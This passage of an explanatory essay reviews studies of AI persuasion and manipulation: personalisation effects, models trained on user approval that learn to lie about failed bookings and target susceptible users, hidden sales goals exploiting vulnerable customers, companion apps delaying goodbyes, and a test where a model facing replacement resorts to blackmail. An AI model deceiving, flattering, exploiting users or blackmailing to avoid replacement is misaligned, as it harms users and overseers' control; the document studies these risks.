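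GPT-5 succeeded in 350 of the 440 tasks that required producing a false belief, or about 80%, and was the only model to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in a little under half. Slater and colleagues find it encouraging that every model did better when the belief was true, but the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others.

These tasks resemble the revealed version of Moore's game. The characters go where the player sends them and believe what they see, so the player never has to find out what anyone thinks. GPT-5's score therefore isn't evidence that it would have questioned a reticent target better than o3, but the score shows that user information outside a profile also matters. Suppose the firm's assistant decides which documents a customer sees and in what order. It would need only a record of what she had already opened to give her a false impression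 of a fund. A rule against storing her age, income or past conversations would leave that record in place.

### What a profile adds to a political argument

Moore's experiments are too small to show how much a profile helps a system persuade people in ordinary conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample of 76,977 adults in the UK, who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

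The researchers tried three ways of personalising the argument. The simplest was to include the participant's starting opinion and her explanation of it in the model's instructions. The second was to fine-tune models on past conversations, about half of which came with personal details such as the participant's age, education, ideology and party. The third was to generate at least a dozen candidate replies and use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most, to pick one. The reward model was sometimes given the personal details and sometimes not.

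Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point. The average persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points, so removing the profile would reduce the effect by roughly a twentieth.

Other changes had much larger effects. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Two of the strategies that depend most on the listener, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, and in moral reframing, the persuader fits the case to the listener's values.

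The researchers also counted factual claims. Prompts that produced more claims per conversation produced larger shifts in opinion, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. At that rate, personalisation had about the same effect as 1.4 additional claims (0.43 divided by 0.30). That is very few compared with the difference that prompting made, since one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

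That figure gives only a rough sense of scale. The 0.43 comes from an experiment that randomly assigned whether a model had the personal information. The 0.30 is a slope fitted across eight prompts. The prompts were also randomly assigned, but asking for facts also changes the tone of the conversation and leaves less room for stories or questions, and any of these could account for part of the shift. Nobody tested the effect of adding a single claim to an otherwise identical conversation. Even if the slope were causal, combining the ends of the two confidence intervals would make personalisation equivalent to anywhere from 0.6 to 2.8 claims.

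### Why other studies found larger effects

Earlier studies had made personalisation look more powerful. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that short messages from ChatGPT, including advertisements, were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality or values. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 beat human opponents in brief online debates when it had a few demographic facts about its opponent. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to rule out chance.

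These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares GPT-4 given personal information with a human, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared the same models with and without personal information. Matz and colleagues compared messages that suited a reader with messages that suited her less well. A badly matched message may put her off, and a model that knows nothing about her would not necessarily write one.

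The user's chance to speak also matters. The writer of a single advertisement knows only what the profile contains, but in a seven-turn conversation the user explains what she thinks and why, and the model can adapt with or without a profile. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much advance knowledge of her adds to what she reveals as she talks. A debate with fixed stages gives her fewer chances to explain herself, which may be one reason personal details seemed to matter more in Salvi's study.

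Subject matter could explain some of the rest. People often have settled opinions on taxation or immigration, and facts bear on those opinions. Taste matters more when people choose a phone or a holiday, and an appeal to the buyer's personality may be as good a reason as any other. Matz and colleagues also relied largely on readers' ratings of how persuasive a message was, and a message can seem persuasive without changing what anyone does. Both earlier studies had far smaller samples, and small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

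For politics, the large study deserves more weight. It is a poorer guide to the case of the woman with the savings, because choosing a fund is somewhat like choosing a product and depends on personal circumstances in a way that an opinion about transport policy does not. Personalisation could help the firm more than the 0.43-point figure suggests.

### Slowing the system down

A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested a different restriction, on how much the system could say and how fast. It compared recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours each. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied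 what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI had to reply at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared and its own effect fell by 4.2 points. That drop is about ten times what personalisation added in the 2025 study, although the models and conditions were different.

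The restriction cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Dividing the lost 4.2 points by the 25 lost claims gives about 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the earlier slope. At this rate, the benefit of personalisation would equal about 2.5 claims, which is another reason not to take the 1.4 figure literally. The restriction also changed more than the number of claims. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less.

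Understanding the listener did not make the human persuaders much more persuasive either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to use the same basic pitch with everyone, explaining in concrete terms what a donation achieves, though it could still adapt to each person's replies. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

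Much of the influence had faded when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the opinion experiments. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

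### What withholding information takes away

If a firm withholds customers' profiles, its assistant can no longer open with the argument that suits a recently divorced man of sixty, or avoid the one subject on which he is well informed. It also becomes harder for the assistant to single out users to manipulate, a danger that grows when a system learns from users' approval. In an ordinary political conversation, having a profile makes very little difference on average, but it helps a great deal against someone who volunteers nothing, can't be charmed and changes her mind only when the right facts come up, as o3's results against the bot show. The restriction may therefore do most for people who are already fairly well protected.

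The assistant can still use everything the customer says, and the woman with the savings will probably answer if it asks what she wants the money for. The firm could stop the assistant from asking, or delete personal details from her messages before they reach the model. But if the assistant has no information about when her rent is due, it may recommend a fund she can't withdraw from in time.

The assistant can also still present many factual claims, including invented ones. If the firm wants to reduce the assistant's influence as such, the evidence favours limiting the length and speed of its replies over limiting what it knows about the customer. But those limits would also remove some true and useful claims.

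### Persuasion scores and manipulation

Like Akbulut and colleagues' scores, these figures count every change of mind the same way, so they don't measure manipulation. Most of the political issues had no correct answer against which to judge the change. The results therefore can't show whether the 0.43 points from personalisation came from exploiting people or from addressing each person's actual concern.

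The effect of piling up facts is just as ambiguous, because a system that knows little about a user can still change her mind with invented facts rather than honest reasons. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues identified, fact-checking rated 29.7% of the claims inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The falsehoods may have been a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion, since a Llama model that the researchers told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The 2026 study suggests that people are poor at noticing false claims, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

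Moore's game shows how a persuader can use knowledge of a person to manipulate them without lying. In the worked example, the persuader wins by telling the target two true things and not mentioning option B, which the target would have chosen if it had known everything. An adviser who did this to a client would be exploiting her ignorance. An honest adviser could use the same knowledge of what she doesn't know and what she values to tell her about B directly.

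These studies also used fairly harmless information, such as an opinion about a policy, a level of education or a party affiliation. A gambling debt or a recent bereavement would be more useful to a manipulator. Averages can also hide rare but serious cases. If a profile moved one person in fifty by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would still be 0.43. Finally, the participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger, usually for 15 minutes or less, whereas a companion chatbot may talk to the same lonely person every night for a year.

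None of these experiments compared good and bad recommendations with and without a user profile, so we don't yet know whether withholding the profile reduces manipulation or only makes the assistant less convincing.

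## Learning from user approval and the targeting of susceptible users

The persuaders in those experiments were pursuing an assigned goal. A chatbot can also learn to manipulate without being told to, if its developer trains it on users' approval. Ratings and engagement figures are easy to collect, but training on them can reward flattery as readily as good advice.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, the developer scores them, and each update makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The next round then has more of them to reinforce. A manipulative tactic can spread this way without anyone having thought of it, as long as it turns up by chance and scores well.

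### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model towards the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, which they treated as thumbs-up, and away from the bottom-rated sixteenth, which they treated as thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with new conversations.

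Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users wondered whether to try something risky such as gambling, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a therapy setting, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit and rewarded the model for giving it. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan.

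Few real therapy users would reward harmful advice, so the researchers made most of the simulated users prefer sound advice. They called the rest "gameable" because a harmful reply could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while behaving properly with everyone else. It identified gameable users from notes, supposedly kept from earlier sessions, that described them as, for example, gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

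The researchers decided in advance how many users would be gameable, so this experiment can't be used to estimate how many real people are. It shows what training does if such people exist. The harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one model. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead paid annotators about factual and coding questions.

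### When it pays to be selective

A toy model shows why a system would single out 2% of its users. Suppose an honest reply scores 0 with everyone, while a manipulative reply gains 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 0.5 from anyone else. If a share *p* of users is susceptible, manipulating everyone scores *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is more than a third. A system that can identify the susceptible users does better by manipulating only them.

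| Share of users who are susceptible | Manipulated by a system that can't tell users apart | Manipulated by a system that can |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | nobody | 2% |
| 20% | nobody | 20% |
| 40% | everybody | 40% |

Removing the system's ability to tell users apart therefore protects everyone in the first two rows. In the third row it makes things worse, because the system manipulates the other 60% of users as well, although manipulation on that scale would be easier to notice.

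Most real systems have only imperfect clues about which users are susceptible. In the toy model, a system gains from manipulating a user once the odds that the user is susceptible are better than 1 to 2. If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds before any clue are 1 to 49, so a clue has to be more than 24.5 times as common among susceptible users as among others. If 20% are susceptible, a clue only has to be more than twice as common. Making a system's information about its users less precise could therefore protect susceptible users if they are a small minority, but do little for them if they are a larger one.

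The threshold also depends on how much a manipulative reply bothers users who aren't susceptible. If it lowers their approval by only 0.05 points, using it on everybody raises average approval once 5% of users are susceptible. A subtle tactic that annoys almost nobody can therefore raise average approval with hardly any targeting.

Selective manipulation is hard to find by sampling. If a system manipulates 2% of its users, an auditor who reads one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no manipulated users. The auditor would need to sample 149 users to bring that chance below 5%, and would still have to recognise the manipulation. Standard benchmarks also failed to detect it in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to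 hear) and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

### Deleting the profile

Williams and colleagues tested several versions of an obvious remedy, deleting the notes that identified gameable users. Half the users in these tests were gameable. When a user's opening message still contained fairly clear hints, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the notes. With faint hints, it had difficulty distinguishing users after one message but not after two.

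Williams and colleagues then gave both groups identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. Harmful behaviour appeared in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The model made many mistakes, but it still distinguished the groups far better than chance. They expected these figures to change with the proportion of gameable users, for the same reason as in the toy model. A clue that is 3.75 times as common among susceptible users as among others (75 divided by 20) makes targeting worthwhile only when more than about 12% of users are susceptible.

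In another version, the notes recorded whether each user liked red or blue instead of how gullible they were. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target those who liked red. A model therefore doesn't need to understand vulnerability to target gameable users, and a developer who removes every psychological label from a profile may leave a harmless-looking detail that the model can use just as well.

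*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes training models on what each individual likes, which is the opposite of deleting profiles. It concedes that this would give a system powerful ways to manipulate people, such as gradually shifting their preferences in a profitable direction.

### Safeguards during training

Williams and colleagues also tried to remove the harm while still training on user feedback. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at up to 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the therapy model's harmful behavior, but they improved its benchmark scores, which came close to hiding the harm.

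The researchers next had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in a fourth version they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This new tactic is harder to catch because warning someone about the weather is sometimes good advice.

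Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a dependable check either. When the researchers asked the therapy model to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would have found few. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so these justifications don't establish why the model gave the advice.

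### Real ratings and newer models

Later work with real feedback shows the same mechanism in a milder form. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on predictions of which messages would receive a "Love" reaction. Messages with affectionate sign-offs had often received one, so the model began to overuse lines such as "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the prediction and to 2.8% with a heavy one. Only the model trained with the heavy weight said "bye" repetitively, which suggests limiting the weight helps.

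*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which improved conversational models in production, avoided optimising directly for predicted thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a final, concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, which rewarded flattery. An assistant trained this way would have little reason to ask the woman when her rent is due. *CharacterFlywheel* kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, which weakens the incentive towards long answers and flattery but does not remove it.

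A chatbot may also exploit vulnerable people without being trained on user approval. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models hidden sales goals in 540 everyday scenarios. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended when it had no goal, and then told it to get the customer to take the other one. The model had no stored profile of the customer, but the customer's message contained either a vulnerability or its opposite, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now".

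Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and twelve used the customer's distress or money worries to do so. In one case, an airline's assistant told a customer short of money to take a $150 voucher over a $420 refund because money was so tight. Across the nine open-source models, a plain sales instruction that didn't mention vulnerability increased how often the models used the customer's situation as leverage. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those with plenty, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. These were single replies to invented customers, and nobody measured whether a real customer would have given in.

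Changing one sentence and comparing the replies is also a better way to audit than drawing a random sample, since every pair includes the vulnerable customer. But it only works for vulnerabilities the auditor thinks of, and few auditors would think to test a favourite colour. Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate sales pitches that exploit a customer's situation from other pitches. The best were right 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply, while general-purpose models used as judges averaged at most 62%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting and exploitative sentences use much the same words.

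### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, often make money from the time people spend on them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies by hand.

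On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user in the conversation, such as guilt, a demand for an answer or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' well-being, never used these tactics. This difference is consistent with commercial incentives contributing to the tactics, but one app isn't enough to prove it. The audit also didn't establish whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or the characters' personalities.

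To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six fixed replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference from the neutral reply divided by the typical spread between individuals.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Effect on messages (*d*) |
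|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | – |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.31 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Says it exists solely for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.43 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more messages, though the averages in their table give a ratio of nearly 16. The increase was about three messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of users repeated that they were leaving. People stayed out of curiosity or answered out of anger, and there was no sign that enjoyment kept them. The experiment had also told participants to say goodbye,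 so people who really need to leave might respond differently.

These tactics need very little user modelling. The lines were the same for everyone, and in a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" line worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. The system only has to recognise a goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues did in real chat logs with a list of 60 expressions. Making a companion worse at reading emotions would therefore not prevent these tactics. A rule that it must answer a goodbye with a goodbye would stop them, at least until the system learned to start holding people back a few messages before the goodbye.

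The users' reactions also suggest which tactics would survive training on approval. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the "one more thing" line. People still rated that line as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Training on retention would therefore tend to remove the crude tactics and keep the most effective one. In the toy model, the line would lose almost no approval from users who resist it, so training would not push the system to use it only on susceptible users.

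### Taking away the incentive

Restricting what a system knows about a user can't prevent tactics that don't need that knowledge. The alternative is to change what the system gains by manipulating. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a general method for doing this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers can't simply reward the right beliefs, so Farquhar and colleagues try to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing them.

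The approach starts from a diagram of causes and effects. If an arrow runs from the system's action to a person's beliefs, and another from those beliefs to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to control the beliefs. Ordinary training looks for the action *a* that maximises *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ), where *U* is the reward and *Z*ₐ is the state of the person's beliefs after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with *U*(*a*, *Z*₀), where *Z*₀ is the state that would have followed from some default action. The system's action can still change the person's beliefs, but that change no longer affects its reward.

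In one demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. With the path-specific objective, the agent is scored as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause.

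In the savings example, this would remove the reward for inventing a midnight deadline. The lie earns a sale only because the woman believes it, and the calculation would use what she would have believed after a plain, factual reply. In the toy model, the manipulative reply would lose its 1-point gain, so it would never increase the reward, however many users were susceptible and however well the system could identify them. Restricting the ability can't guarantee this, because its effect depends on both factors.

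A path-specific objective suits some kinds of manipulation better than others. The simulated therapy users already wanted encouragement and approved of it immediately. The model didn't need to change their beliefs to win approval, so it would still be rewarded if those beliefs were held fixed. Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they describe their model as exploiting flaws in users' feedback rather than modifying the users. Preventing that exploitation requires a better measure of what is good for the user, since a path-specific objective deals with the modification of users.

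Honest advice also works by changing beliefs. If the designers treat everything the woman believes as delicate, the assistant has no incentive to tell her that selling now would lock in her losses. They would have to separate her fear, or her false beliefs, from what she learns legitimately, which is the same distinction between manipulation and persuasion that is hard to make elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

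They also acknowledge that designers need a correct causal diagram and some way to observe beliefs. Designers must also estimate what would have happened after the default action. Over several steps, no experiment can establish this without further assumptions, though a simulation can calculate it. Even then, the method removes only the incentive, and harm can still occur as a side effect. In a simulated news service where people grew fonder of whatever topics they saw, the path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in their preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

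Developers can already use cruder remedies, such as replacing user ratings with ratings from paid annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on people in general but can't learn to target an individual's weaknesses. The firm could also judge its assistant's advice by how customers fare months later, though this would be slow and the results would partly reflect the market rather than the advice.

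None of this binds the company that deploys the finished model, which can restore the incentive with one sentence of instructions, as the voucher case shows. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require companies to register such goals. They also found two models that didn't target vulnerable customers. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did, but it was less likely to use a customer's situation as leverage when the customer was short of money. Other models exploited that information, but in one reply GPT-5.4-mini used it to advise a customer against paying for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. It isn't clear from this result what in its training made the difference.

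## Removing or suppressing representations inside the model

Changing what a model is rewarded for in training doesn't remove its ability to read people. A developer who doubts that better rewards will keep preventing bad behaviour may prefer to remove that ability, or to suppress whatever inside the model leads to the behaviour. Developers can filter the pretraining data, use unlearning, edit the model's weights, steer its activations, or train it not to show emotion.

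Some experiments on these methods test whether a model can follow what a character in a story believes. Others examine emotion patterns that shape the model's own conduct, and Holmov and colleagues studied what a model infers about its user. Success with one of these doesn't establish success with another. For example, if a developer suppresses desperation in a model and it stops cheating on programming tasks, we still don't know whether it can tell that a user is frightened.

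### Filtering the training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany wants lawmakers to ban research on behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data. The ban would cover findings on loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain), anchoring, herd behaviour and the effect of time pressure on decisions. He argues that checking a dataset before training is easier than foreseeing every way around a finished model's safeguards.

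Skladany reports no experiment, and he grants that a system might infer people's weaknesses from the way they communicate. This concession weakens his case more than he acknowledges. A model can learn that "last chance" sells without a paper on loss aversion, because advertisements and sales letters are full of such phrases. The filter would remove the research but leave these examples. It would also remove material that could help an assistant explain to a customer why a countdown timer is making her anxious.

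A developer could check a filter by training one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, then briefly training both on the missing subject. If the filtered model catches up almost at once, it had probably learned most of the ability from other text. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues ran a demanding test of this kind on knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filtered models resisted relearning through as many as 10,000 steps of further training, far longer than models that had learned the material and then been made to forget it. But the filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

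That exception matters more for social abilities than for biology, because few users paste technical details about pathogens into a chat, whereas a frightened customer's message reveals her fear. A filter's effects could last through retraining and still do little to stop a model from using that fear.

### Unlearning

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further until it performs badly on the unwanted subject and about as well as before on everything else. This changes weights throughout the model. A low score on the subject afterwards is only weak evidence that the training removed the knowledge, because the model may have stopped giving the answers while keeping what it needs to produce them.

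Relearning speed is a better measure. If an unlearned model regains its old score at recognising emotions after 20 steps of training, while a comparable model that never had the ability needs 2,000, the unlearning suppressed the ability but left most of it intact. Zora Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the effects of leading methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer conversations might therefore restore a social ability that the developer thought had been removed.

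Developers also find it harder to specify what a model should forget, because they can list documents about a pathogen but not all the texts from which a model learns about people. Studies that damage selected parts of a model give some idea of which other abilities it loses along with social reasoning.

### Damaging the weights behind theory of mind

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the model weights that matter most in theory-of-mind tests. The journal version appeared that August as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind* (Stevens Institute of Technology, *Mind Readers*, 2025). In a typical test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model completes one sentence about what the bag contains and another about what Sam believes it contains. In a control story, Sam opens the bag first, so her belief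 matches the facts.

The researchers measured how sharply the model's errors on such stories respond to a small change in each weight by averaging the square of that weight's gradient. They selected the most sensitive weights, at most five in every 100,000, excluding any that were also important for ordinary web text. They set the selected weights to the average of the unselected weights in the same matrix. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

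The targeted change lowered Llama-3-8B's average score from 61.7 to 49.0, but separating the published scores for the two false-belief tasks from those for the six controls makes it less clear that the change removed theory of mind.

| Model | False-belief stories, before and after | Control stories, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57 → 26 | 63 → 57 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78 → 80 | 55 → 42 |
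| Average of 14 models | 41 → 32 | 63 → 50 |

On average, false-belief and control scores both fell by about a fifth. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the false-belief score rose slightly, so the overall decline came from the controls. The change therefore didn't specifically remove the ability to represent a belief that differs from reality.

The damaged models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Wu and colleagues trace this to rotary position embedding, which many models use to track word order. It rotates the numbers representing each word by an angle that depends on the word's position. The sensitive weights are concentrated where this mechanism is most active, and a model that loses track of word order will struggle to follow any story about who moved the keys. Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary embedding, improved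 slightly after the same treatment, from 61.8 to 63.4.

The damage is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried about 25 settings for each model and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most. Random changes didn't do the same harm, which suggests that the effect isn't only a result of picking the most harmful setting.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a method from brain imaging to compare a model's activations on stories about mental states with its activations on matched stories about other things. For example, one story was about a man's outdated belief about his keys, and another was about an outdated bus timetable. In 20 models, they set to zero the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units. Scores fell on theory of mind and on pragmatics, which means understanding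 what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony or hints. The researchers found no credible fall on two tests of general language.

This looks more selective, but much of the damage may have come from switching off units, regardless of which ones. Theory of mind fell by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical analysis, only 0.06 more than when they switched off an equal number of the least responsive units. They also could not establish that pragmatics suffered more than general language did. Switching off the theory-of-mind units did similar harm to entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where objects are. Like the results on word order, this suggests that social reasoning depends partly on keeping track of information, which many other tasks also require.

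If the assistant lost pragmatics, the ability to infer what people mean from context, the investment firm would have a practical problem. A customer who writes "I suppose I should just sell everything, then" may be giving an order, asking for reassurance or being sarcastic. If the assistant can't tell these apart, it is dangerous in a different way from one that manipulates customers.

Both studies tested models on invented characters. To learn whether an edit protects real users, a developer would also have to test what the edited model infers from natural conversations and whether it can still win Moore's persuasion game. The developer should then check whether the model relearns the task, because a damaged model may soon learn another way to do it.

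### How Anthropic found emotion patterns

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't permanently remove an ability, but it can show whether an internal pattern affects behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues used it to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion representations.

For each of the 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting from the fiftieth token (a word or part of a word) of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions, so the vector for "desperate" captures how stories about desperation differ from the rest. Finally, they removed directions along which activations also vary in emotionally neutral text.

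The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user claims to have taken Tylenol for back pain, activation of the "afraid" vector rises as the dose goes from safe to dangerous, though little else in the message changes. Steering with the vectors also affects which activities the model says it prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues scored 64 activities with the Elo system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the standard Elo formula, an activity the model chose half the time would be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added.

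Near the end of a user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the emotion in that message, and just before the reply they reflect the emotion in the reply to come. The researchers tested prompts where the two should differ, including one from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended. Readings at the two points correlated at only 0.11. The reading just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better than the reading from the user's message did (0.87 versus 0.59).

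The effect of steering may therefore depend on where in the conversation a developer applies it. Subtracting the "afraid" vector only while the model writes might make its reply sound less alarmed and leave its reading of the customer mostly intact. Subtracting the vector everywhere could interfere with both the reply's tone and that reading. It might also weaken the model's recognition of danger. When a user reports feeling great after 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for more, the "terrified" vector's activation rises even though the user isn't afraid.

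### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does so. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose sharply as the model considered how little time it had and decided on blackmail.

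Steering showed that the vector influences the model's behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that pushing the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and the opposite push lowered it to zero. In separate programming tasks that could not be passed honestly, Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding "desperate" increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it.

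Suppressing negative emotions isn't always safer. Reducing the "nervous" representation increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness had been restraining the model. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have counted the change from moderate to strong anger as an improvement.

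Sofroniew and colleagues linked positive vectors, including "happy", "loving" and "calm", to more sycophancy, and suppressing such vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The setting that prevents blackmail may therefore also make an assistant more sycophantic, for example quicker to agree that a customer should sell everything tonight.

These experiments all measured what the model did. None of the blackmail or cheating results shows that it inferred less about a user or was less able to manipulate real people.

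### Cheating without visible desperation

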